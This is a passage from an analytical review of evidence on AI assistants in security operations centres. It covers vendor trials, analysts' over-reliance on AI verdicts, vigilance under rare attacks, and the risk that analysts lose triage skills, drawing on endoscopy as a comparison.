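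Participants could paste in Copilot's text unchanged, so their summaries may give some indication of what Copilot would have scored alone. Novices with Copilot covered an average of 10.6 of 15 key facts, compared with 7.0 for professionals with Copilot. Novices may have pasted in Copilot's summary while professionals cut it down, in which case expert editing lowered the score. But novices also covered more facts than professionals when neither group had Copilot (5.9 compared with 4.7), so the professionals may just have written less. Grading Copilot's unedited summaries would have helped to show which explanation is right.

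The scoring also favoured AI. A language model marked the summaries by counting key facts, and the researchers did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so invented details did not lower a summary's score. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks closely matched to Copilot's features. In real work, an analyst must first figure out which questions to ask.

A later Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found that Copilot made IT administrators about 35% more accurate and cut their time by 31%. However, they were working on accounts and devices rather than investigating attacks as analysts do.

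The Dropzone trial, from mid-2025, tested an AI agent that investigates alerts by itself. Participants examined one alert about unauthorised access to cloud storage and another about a series of failed logins. The control group used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. The group with the agent worked much faster, and because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the agent was probably the reason.

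The reported figures all suggest that the AI agent improves analysts' accuracy, but the size of the gain is less clear. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* reports accuracy of 97% with the agent and 86% without it for the first alert, and 85% and 81% for the second. Those are relative gains of 13% and 5%, well below the advertised 22% and 29%. The larger figures may come from a different measure. Dropzone AI describes them as the increased likelihood of reaching the correct conclusion, but its *Beyond the Hype* page describes them as accuracy "in identifying required actions".

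The Cloud Security Alliance also reports that the agent protected analysts from fatigue. The detail in reports fell by 27% from the first alert to the second in the control group but held steady in the group that used the agent. However, two investigations are a short test of fatigue, and the second alert may have needed less explanation. The trial also does not show whether the agent helps with triage, because both alerts had already passed that stage.

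Virtualization Review treats the two groups' similar confidence ratings as a sign that analysts were not relying on the agent too much. Confidence ratings alone can't show this, because over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI output, and testing for it requires cases in which the agent makes a mistake.

The trial did not score the agent's own reports on the two alerts, although it could have used the same scoring guide as for everyone else's. It therefore can't rule out that the agent alone would have outperformed the team, by reaching the right conclusion more than 97% of the time on the first alert and more than 85% on the second.

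### An experiment that scored the AI alone

Tariq and colleagues did score the AI alone. In their experiment, 34 people from varied backgrounds sorted emails with help from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model. Another 24 people, all with some background in computer science, judged samples of network traffic with help from GPT-4. None of the participants was a professional security analyst, and both models date from 2023.

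| Task | AI alone (F1) | People alone (F1) | Team (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The team outperformed people alone and the AI alone on each task, which would be complementarity if the figures were reliable. But each person judged only six emails or four traffic samples, half of them with the AI's help. The AI's precision and recall match what it would have scored on just those items by flagging all three phishing emails and two of the three legitimate ones, and by catching one of the two intrusions without a false alarm. If that is how they were calculated, one more correct verdict on each task would have raised the AI's F1 score to 0.86 on emails and 1.00 on intrusions, both above the team's.

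The gain over unaided people is also uncertain. The published rates imply that teams caught 18 of 24 intrusions, about four more than people would have caught at their unaided rate, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because everyone did the intrusion task alone first and then with the AI. The phishing experiment varied the order, but its gain was smaller.

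The experiment is more informative about how people respond to advice. Across both tasks, participants initially gave a wrong answer when the AI was right in 42 cases, and they switched to the right answer in 28 of them. By contrast, the clinicians in the studies collected by Campagner and colleagues kept their wrong answers more often than not. Experience may explain the difference, since non-experts have less reason to trust their first impression.

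In eight cases, the same openness to advice led participants to abandon a right answer because the AI's advice was wrong. In the phishing task, the odds of participants following an answer were about five times as high when it was worded confidently as when it was worded hesitantly. Tariq and colleagues found that people tended to accept confident advice even when it was incorrect and sometimes ignored correct advice that sounded unsure. One participant wrote that the AI had "convinced me to change my mind (easily)". Confident wording is therefore useful only if the AI is right more often when it sounds confident.

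People who began the phishing task with the AI later did better when they worked alone. Tariq and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the AI taught participants something. It may have, but people who started without the AI also improved during the task, and no group worked alone throughout. The later test consisted of three emails in the same session, so it can't show how months of AI use affect an analyst's skill.

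### What records from live operations can show

Experiments use artificial incidents, and participants know that researchers are watching them. Records from live operations avoid both problems, but the organisations they cover chose whether to adopt AI.

In their 2024 study, Bono and colleagues compared organisations that had adopted AI with similar ones that had not. This comparison accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as a month with unusually few attacks, but not for changes that accompany the decision to adopt. If an organisation buys an AI assistant and hires three analysts in the same quarter, for example, its incidents will probably close sooner, and the improvement will look like an effect of the assistant. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause because of unmeasured differences like this.

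The statistical evidence is also thin. Resolution time fell significantly only in the third month after adoption (*p* = 0.0487, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). If AI had no effect and the three monthly tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about 14% of the time. But analysts may need a couple of months to learn a new tool, which would produce the same pattern.

Even a real reduction in resolution time would not show that analysts' verdicts had improved, because hastily closing incidents as harmless also shortens the average.

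The 2025 study came closer to measuring accuracy because it tracked how often staff reopened an incident after closing it. The chance of reopening was 68% lower with AI, which might mean that analysts were making fewer mistakes. But this result depended on one of the researchers' data filters. Without that filter, the reduction was 19% and not statistically significant. Reopening also reveals only the mistakes that somebody notices.

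The other three measures were the number of alerts per incident, the time to classify an alert about leaked data, and the time to resolve conflicting device settings. Improvements in these suggest that AI makes routine work quicker, but they don't show how many attacks a SOC catches.

### AI assistants in working SOCs

Field studies give a better idea of what analysts use AI for. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites research by Singh and colleagues on 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts put to a language model over ten months, or only about seven queries per analyst per month. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made decisions themselves.

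*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months that two researchers spent in a multinational company's SOC, where they built AI tools with the staff. One tool wrote searches for the company's log system. Its first version relied mainly on examples from the security vendor's website, and analysts found its output poor. They used it more after the researchers added examples from the analysts' own work and a separate box for pasting in logs. The evidence is qualitative, but it suggests that an AI system may need local knowledge before it can help.

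Banstola and colleagues timed the triage of eight tickets, once by hand and once with the AI companion for each ticket, and alternated which came first. They report an average saving of about 40%, although their published times give a total saving of 36%. The companion cut the time by 56% when manual triage came first, but by only 4% when the companion came first, because whoever did the second triage already knew the ticket.

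The following table, calculated from the published times, separates the two effects.

| Average triage time | First time through the ticket | Second time through the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 15.9 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| With the AI companion | 10.0 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The companion saved about a third of the time in both columns, which is probably a fairer estimate than either 4% or 56%. But each average comes from only four tickets, and the people doing the triage had built the tool.

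In the later deployment, analysts could choose whether to use the companion. The three who used it most closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Nobody had measured how long they took without it, so the researchers relied on the analysts' own estimates. The first analyst had estimated about 15 minutes for a typical ticket, and the second 10 to 20. The third, whose median was 20.6 minutes, had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it is unclear whether that analyst saved any time.

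Such estimates can be far off. In the Copilot trial, novices thought the assistant had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only about five minutes longer. Many people in the control group gave up early, which explains part of that gap. In the university SOC, analysts may also have chosen tickets they expected the companion to handle well. The measured times include interruptions, which biases them in the other direction.

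Analysts rarely used the companion until it began attaching screenshots of its sources, which let them check its evidence without repeating the searches. Their use of it rose from 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. One analyst caught an invented web address by asking the companion where the address had come from.

Analysts agreed with the companion's verdict on 72 of the 108 tickets. When they disagreed, they nearly always considered the alert less serious than the companion did. Of the 40 tickets it labeled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, and of the 30 it labeled malicious, they closed 7 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet. The alerts looked odd in isolation, but analysts knew that students on the campus network often run such services. This supports the premise that analysts and AI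 make different mistakes, at least when the AI lacks local knowledge.

The published counts also imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's "benign" verdicts. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so those tickets may have involved no attacks, or the analysts may have missed every attack that the companion missed. It is also unclear whether analysts were right when they dismissed more serious verdicts. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who reviewed flagged emails removed false alarms but also rejected some real attacks.

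### Why these studies rarely test for complementarity

There is good evidence that AI makes analysts faster. Randomised trials found time savings with different tools and tasks, and the small field studies suggest the same. AI also made people more accurate in the trials, but the gains for professionals in the Copilot trial were modest. The main reason for caution is that Microsoft or Dropzone AI had a product to promote in every randomised trial with professional analysts, and vendors have less reason to publish trials in which their products fail.

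Time savings alone can't show that a human-AI team outperforms either alone, because an AI working alone takes even less of analysts' time. The team's verdicts must also be better than the AI's, and most of these studies didn't measure the quality of the AI's verdicts without analysts.

Adding an AI-alone arm would often have taken little extra work. Dropzone's agent already produces complete investigations, which graders could have scored alongside the analysts' answers. An assistant such as Copilot depends on someone to ask questions, so the researchers would have had to decide what counts as working alone. A fixed list of questions written in advance would have been enough for a basic comparison.

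The greater difficulty in field studies is finding out which verdicts were right. The university researchers already had the companion's original verdict and the analyst's final one for every ticket. Independent experts could review the 36 tickets on which the two differed to see whether the analysts' changes were improvements. They would also need to check tickets on which the two agreed, to find mistakes that both made.

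A study by Kramer and colleagues, cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, did examine AI working alone. Using 50 real incidents and 18 analysts, it found that incident summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked with the AI, the summaries could be more readable and consistent and take less effort. People may therefore improve on the AI alone when writing incident summaries. But this result may not carry over to triage, because the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did relatively better at creative tasks such as writing than at choosing between fixed options.

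## Over-reliance when alerts are many and attacks are rare

The argument for human review also assumes that analysts can tell which AI verdicts are wrong. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent wrongly dismiss an attack missed it far more often than analysts who saw no verdict. But the trial took each person only about an hour, and one email in five was malicious. In a working SOC, alerts never stop arriving and most are harmless, which may make wrong verdicts harder to spot.

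### Trusting AI too much or too little

Automation bias and complacency can both cause over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output over contrary evidence. Complacent analysts check less than they should because the system is usually right, so they never see the contrary evidence. Training analysts to weigh evidence better might reduce automation bias, but it won't help those who have stopped checking for evidence.

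*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong output. One SOC manager described a language model that kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious. If an analyst had cut off the backup server on its advice, that would have been an error of commission. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no concern, as when an analyst ignores an intrusion that the AI did not flag. Omissions usually do more harm in a SOC, but experiments that ask people to respond to explicit advice mostly measure errors of commission.

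Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In terms of the override condition, over-reliance lowers the share of wrong verdicts that analysts reverse (*c*), and aversion raises the share of right verdicts that they reverse (*w*). Making analysts more sceptical of everything the AI tells them is likely to raise both *c* and *w*, so a remedy for over-reliance has to be judged by its effect on both.

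### Long watches and rare targets

People miss targets even when no AI is advising them, partly because attention tends to decline during monitoring. According to *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, hundreds of laboratory studies have found this decline, which sometimes begins within five minutes. It can occur even when targets are fairly common. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images of which 10% to 20% were targets, and they detected fewer targets as time went on.

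People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested both effects with a simulated security task. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers watched a scrolling list of network addresses and port numbers and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already on the screen. The researchers varied how often the list updated and what share of updates contained a match.

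| Updates with a match | Updates per minute | Detected, first 10 minutes | Detected, last 10 minutes | Detected, whole session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 96% | 80% | 89% |
| 5% | 8 | 88% | 75% | 89% |
| 20% | 16 | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| 5% | 16 | 60% | 44% | 56% |

Across all four conditions, detection stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then fell to 69%. Pace made more difference than rarity. Rare targets were no harder to catch at the slow pace, but at the fast pace people caught 56% of them, compared with 77% of frequent targets. With only six people in each condition, this combined effect fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

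Triage differs from this task in ways that could protect analysts. They investigate alerts one at a time, usually set their own pace, and rely more on judgment than on matching numbers. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* found little decline in vigilance in a task that required thought. But an analyst who has to clear hundreds of AI verdicts in a shift is doing something closer to watching a scrolling list.

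Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested much rarer targets. Their participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call the implication a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks an automated filter removes, the more likely people are to miss those that get through. The experiment is limited evidence about analysts, because the participants had office work to do as well as attacks to report, and at the 1% rate each received only about three attacks.

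*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups, one with 50% false alerts and the other with 86%. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of attacks they caught, but the group with more false alarms was 40% slower and its precision was 47% lower. Most or all of the fall in precision could have come from the lower share of real attacks alone. Someone who catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of harmless alerts has a precision of 80% when half of the alerts are false, but 39% when 86% are false. The experiment did not test truly rare attacks, since one alert in seven was real even in the group with more false alarms.

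People can miss more targets because they have become worse at recognising them or because they have become less willing to raise an alarm. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* cites recent work suggesting that reluctance to raise an alarm can look like a decline in recognition. Some reluctance is rational when attacks are rare, as it was for the emails that the phishing agent had dismissed. It becomes harmful when analysts consider how rare attacks are but forget how much damage a missed one can do.

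How much the rarity of attacks affects a SOC depends on which alerts people review. If AI closes harmless alerts and passes on the rest, attacks make up a larger share of the analysts' queue, which should help them stay alert. Attacks are much rarer among the alerts the AI closed, so anyone who rechecks those is working in the conditions where people do worst. The earlier estimate of 27.5 analyst hours per recovered attack, at a 1% base rate, assumed that analysts would catch the same share of the agent's misses as when attacks were common. If rarity halved that share, each recovered attack would take 55 hours.

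### How much of the queue analysts can check

Even a perfectly attentive analyst can correct an AI's verdict only if she has time to check it. Suppose 600 alerts arrive during an eight-hour shift, and an AI gives a verdict on each. Three analysts are on duty, and after handovers, meetings and incidents, each has six hours left to check verdicts, for a total of 1,080 minutes.

The next table shows how many alerts they can check at different speeds. The 45-minute figure is the median time for a thorough investigation in Kohgadai's survey, and 1.8 minutes is roughly the pace of analysts in the phishing trial. The catch rates are assumptions, set higher for longer checks because those should find more mistakes.

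| Minutes per alert | Alerts checked | Share of the queue | Wrong verdicts caught when checked (assumed) | Share of all wrong verdicts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 24 | 4% | 90% | 4% |
| 10 | 108 | 18% | 60% | 11% |
| 1.8 | 600 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

On these assumptions, the fastest check catches the most mistakes because it covers the whole queue. But quick checks also produce harmful overrides. If the analysts wrongly reopened 5% of the alerts, 30 harmless ones would need a full investigation. At 45 minutes each, that would take 22.5 hours, more than the 18 hours the team had. Requiring a person to review every verdict therefore tends to produce either cursory checks or a backlog.

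The simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* appears to show that reviewing everything can be harmful even when there is time for it, because full review removed most false alarms but also lowered detection. This result follows directly from the model's assumptions. If *p* is the share of alerts that analysts review, then

detection = 0.984 × (1 − 0.10*p*)

false alarms = 0.143 × (1 − 0.95*p*).

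The AI alone detects 98.4% of attacks and flags 14.3% of harmless events. Under the model's assumptions, analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review and dismiss 95% of the false alarms, and the system acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews. Analysts can therefore only stop the system from acting on an alert, so each attack they wrongly dismiss lowers detection.

Many SOCs do the opposite and leave unreviewed alerts uninvestigated. With the same error rates, such a SOC would detect only about 11% of attacks if it reviewed 12% of alerts, and 88.5% if it reviewed all of them. So whether more review helps or hurts detection depends heavily on what happens to unreviewed alerts.

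The paper concludes that the best amount of review lies between none and all, but its equations don't support this. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with *p*. If the costs of misses and false alarms are fixed and review costs the same for each alert, then either reviewing every alert or reviewing none is always at least as good as reviewing some. Reviewing only some could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew. The evidence on pace and attention makes that plausible, but the model keeps their accuracy constant, and the paper leaves fatigue to future work.

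### Which mistakes people catch

The largest of the recent experiments suggests that people usually catch AI mistakes they can see on the screen but often miss those that take expertise to recognise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person judged ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which contained planted errors. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

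Lack of knowledge also led people to reject right answers. Only 21% of participants accepted one company's correct figure, because recognising that it was correct required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. These results come from a handful of tables, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern fits what analysts reported at the university SOC, where they corrected the AI when they had information about the campus network that the AI lacked. Experts don't have this advantage when an attack looks routine to them.

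Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), so mistakes didn't generally make them look more closely. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference to how they judged the rest. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either, although a larger or more attainable one might have.

Extra work did affect their behaviour. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also made fewer harmful overrides. Beck and colleagues present this as a cognitive shortcut that degrades oversight, but overall accuracy was slightly higher in this group (68%, compared with 66%), and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. A SOC that requires analysts to justify overruling the AI in writing could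 also see fewer harmful overrides and more uncorrected errors, which would be a poor result if most of the additional errors were missed attacks.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Among the 1,230 people who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more of the AI's errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. But the AI was wrong in four cases out of seven, which gave sceptics an advantage. If it had been right 98% of the time, the correct answers they rejected might well have outnumbered the extra errors they caught.

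### Training, expertise and familiar tasks

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

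These are shares of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task. Cadets are trained in AI and military decisions, which may explain the difference. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the groups differed in other ways. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had less reason to stick to their own answers.

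The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate aversion to AI advice, because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The number of rounds analyzed matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. Campagner and colleagues provide better evidence that people ignore good advice, since the clinicians they studied often kept a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one.

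Analysts have more expertise than online workers, and a review of the literature suggests that this protects them. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four of those without it had experts do tasks that matched their work. Five of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the outcome, and two used experts on unfamiliar tasks. Three others combined experts with familiar tasks and found much weaker bias. (This breakdown adds up to ten studies, not nine.)

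This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from online workers to a SOC. But the studies being compared differed in many ways, including how hard the task was and what the AI got wrong. Finding no evidence of bias in four studies is also weak support for its absence, and the experts in them were not security analysts. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the agent's wrong dismissals still appeared to sway security analysts doing a familiar kind of task, although the analysts were working quickly and without local knowledge.

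Pathologists also showed some bias on a task from their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Overall, they performed better with the AI. But right assessments from the first session became wrong after inaccurate advice at a rate of 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that earlier medical studies found. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because people don't always give the same estimate twice and no group repeated the task without it.

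The specialists reviewed half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the specialists relied more on the AI. More experienced specialists relied on it less. If the same holds in a SOC, AI advice is most attractive, and the danger of over-reliance greatest, when a junior analyst is working through a long queue.

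### What SOC staff worry about

People who work in SOCs share this concern. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and asked them to rate five risks of using language models. Almost all gave over-reliance the highest rating, above hallucination (the tendency of models to invent information). They mainly feared that a busy analyst would accept a wrong verdict and miss an attack. One security chief described the change from older tools, which mainly produced false alarms, as going "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

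Practitioners mostly blamed human factors for over-reliance. They mentioned inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and how persuasively models present wrong answers. They also thought that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. One manager described how people skip one review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making most of the decisions even though nobody chose that. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output.

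These are perceptions, so they don't show how often over-reliance leads to a missed attack. The researchers also chose the five risks and defined over-reliance for participants as a loss of necessary oversight, which may have made it sound especially serious. Still, unlike short experiments, the interviews describe how checking habits can fade over months.

The analysts who benefit most from AI may be the least able to check it, which is a problem for the second premise. Some practitioners said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others considered such tools most useful for junior staff. In the Copilot trials, novices gained far more than professionals.

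A majority of practitioners wanted models to favour false alarms over missed attacks and leave the final decision to people. This could lead teams to miss more attacks. Suppose that ten of 1,000 alerts are attacks, and an AI flags nine of them along with 5% of the harmless alerts. Analysts receive about 59 alerts, and if they recognise 90% of the attacks, they catch 8.1. A more cautious AI might flag all ten attacks but 20% of the harmless alerts, giving analysts 208 alerts to review. To catch more attacks than before, they would have to recognise more than 81% of them while reviewing about three and a half times as many alerts.

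### Explanations and confidence scores

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce over-reliance, though seeing the AI's reasons might help an analyst spot bad ones. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on average. Ziadeh and Knoche describe some studies in which explanations made people more careful and others in which the same kinds of explanation only added to their workload.

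Practitioners disagreed about this too. Many wanted reasons and sources so that they could check a verdict, but one of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a model can give plausible reasoning for a wrong answer. Such an explanation could increase over-reliance. It may be more useful to distinguish between reasons that analysts have to take on trust and evidence they can check quickly. Ziadeh and Knoche found that people needed less explanation of how the AI works when they could judge its answer directly from a text or an image. Similarly, analysts at the university SOC began to use the AI companion more once it attached screenshots of its sources. But the screenshots show only what the AI looked at, so analysts can't use them to spot a log that it failed to search.

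People who see an AI's confidence scores may not know what level of confidence should lead them to act. If a missed attack is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). When *k* is 10, the threshold is about 9%. The analyst should then escalate even an alert that the AI is 85% confident is harmless, because that score implies a 15% chance of an attack.

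Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that corrects the AI's scores to match how often it is right, then applies this threshold for the analyst. In their simulation on recorded network traffic, the new display greatly reduced the combined harm from errors. The analysts were also simulated, and were set to escalate only alerts scored at 70% or above with the poorly designed display and to use the 9% threshold with the new one. The simulation therefore shows that a lower threshold misses fewer attacks, but it did not test whether real analysts would follow the recommendation.

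Kahn and colleagues tested how people respond to statements about reliability by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the advisers described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers see this as evidence that cadets have better-calibrated trust. However, the experiment randomized whether the advice was right, so the labels did not predict accuracy. If a SOC's analysts respond to such labels as the cadets did, the SOC needs to be sure that the vendor's claims are true.

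The AI could also withhold verdicts when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians but increased the number of conditions they missed. One possible reason is that people take the AI's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, which would be an error of omission. A SOC could be worse off even with higher overall accuracy if its analysts also missed more attacks.

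### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

Another remedy is to have analysts record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation first, and made more accurate decisions when they formed their own view and then used the AI to check it. With both verdicts on record, a SOC can also see where the analyst and the AI disagree and how often each is right.

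Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not remove over-reliance. The cadets and the pathologists both did this, and some still abandoned correct answers. Deciding first can also make people defend their first answer, as may have happened with Campagner and colleagues' clinicians. An analyst who decides alone will also flag more harmless alerts, as the control group in the phishing trial did, so someone has to settle more disagreements.

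The main drawback is time, because the analyst has to do a full triage before the AI can help. At the university SOC, a new ticket took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the companion. At those speeds, the three analysts in the earlier example could handle 67 alerts per shift if they decided first, compared with 108 if they used the AI from the start. They would also need time to compare their verdicts with the AI's. Deciding first would have slowed analysts less in the phishing trial, where seeing the agent's verdicts saved them little time.

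A SOC could ask analysts to decide on only some alerts before seeing the AI's verdict. If it chose the alerts on which the AI was least confident, it would miss the AI's confident mistakes. A random selection would include some of these, but 67 alerts are only 11% of the 600 that arrive in a shift, so analysts would not independently judge most of the alerts that the AI got wrong.

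## Whether analysts keep the skill to check AI

The third premise of the argument for human review is that analysts keep the skill to triage alerts by themselves. Without it, an analyst can't judge an alert before seeing the AI's verdict. She may lose the skill because the AI now does the triage, or never learn it because the AI was already doing the triage when she joined. An analyst who does less triage may also get better at other tasks, such as hunting for intruders, while getting worse at judging an ordinary alert from the logs.

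In some SOCs, analysts' failure to learn the skill probably matters more than their forgetting it. At the commercial SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, tier 1 analysts stayed for only four to six months. If AI did their triage, they would never learn the skill, and they had little time to forget any they already had.

### How triage trains junior analysts

Junior analysts usually learn by repetition, as Zorz (2026) describes in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*. They handle the same phishing lure dozens of times until they know what normal activity looks like, so they can notice when something is wrong. But *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), an evaluation of language models on security incidents, describes junior analysts' tasks, such as alert triage, as having the greatest potential for automation.

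Suppose 600 alerts arrive in a shift and six are attacks. If AI closes 95% of the 594 harmless alerts, analysts see only about 30 of them, the ones that looked most like attacks. They get more practice with suspicious cases but rarely see the ordinary activity they would need to know to check what the AI closed.

The effects of lost skills may take years to appear. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), warned that automated systems may depend on the skills of supervisors who once did the work by hand. Later supervisors won't have those skills. A SOC could therefore get good results from AI until its current senior analysts leave.

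Routine triage is an imperfect way to learn, however. The analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested often reached the right verdict but couldn't explain it. New analysts who learned Kersten and colleagues' 13 checks caught more attacks than those with only ordinary training, so deliberate teaching may replace some of the repetition. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of trainees in a mock SOC, notes that some of what analysts learn on the job, such as how to use features of particular tools, fades anyway.

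### What security workers report

No published study appears to have measured SOC analysts' unaided performance before and after months of working with AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* tracked how analysts used an AI companion during more than a year of fieldwork. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, but this is weak evidence of what they could have done without it.

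The most direct evidence is an August and September 2026 survey by the vendor Swimlane of 500 security workers in the US and UK whose organisations already used AI. *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was limiting them. About 92% of the first group and 91% of the second said AI had made their jobs more satisfying, so managers can't use job satisfaction to tell whether analysts are learning.

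These answers are opinions, and people may judge their own skill poorly. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 92% of respondents were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but the survey didn't test whether they could. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed.

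The survey's main finding about junior staff is also weaker than it looks. Of the 47% of respondents who expected the profession to become harder to enter, most expected employers to raise their requirements. Only 10% of all respondents expected juniors to have fewer opportunities to gain experience.

Hack The Box warns of a "productivity illusion", in which junior staff produce more with AI without becoming more skilled, and of a "Missing Middle" once AI has taken over the tasks that train future senior analysts. It bases these warnings mainly on contest scores. On the easiest NeuroGrid challenges, AI-agent teams had a solve rate of 42.6%, compared with 19.1% for human teams. That suggests AI can do some beginners' tasks, but the contest did not measure what anyone learned. The research firm Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030, according to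 The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*

### Endoscopists after routine AI use

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study counted only colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

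The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or a change over time could explain some or all of the fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use and found no clear loss. They counted procedures in which an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

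| Endoscopists | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

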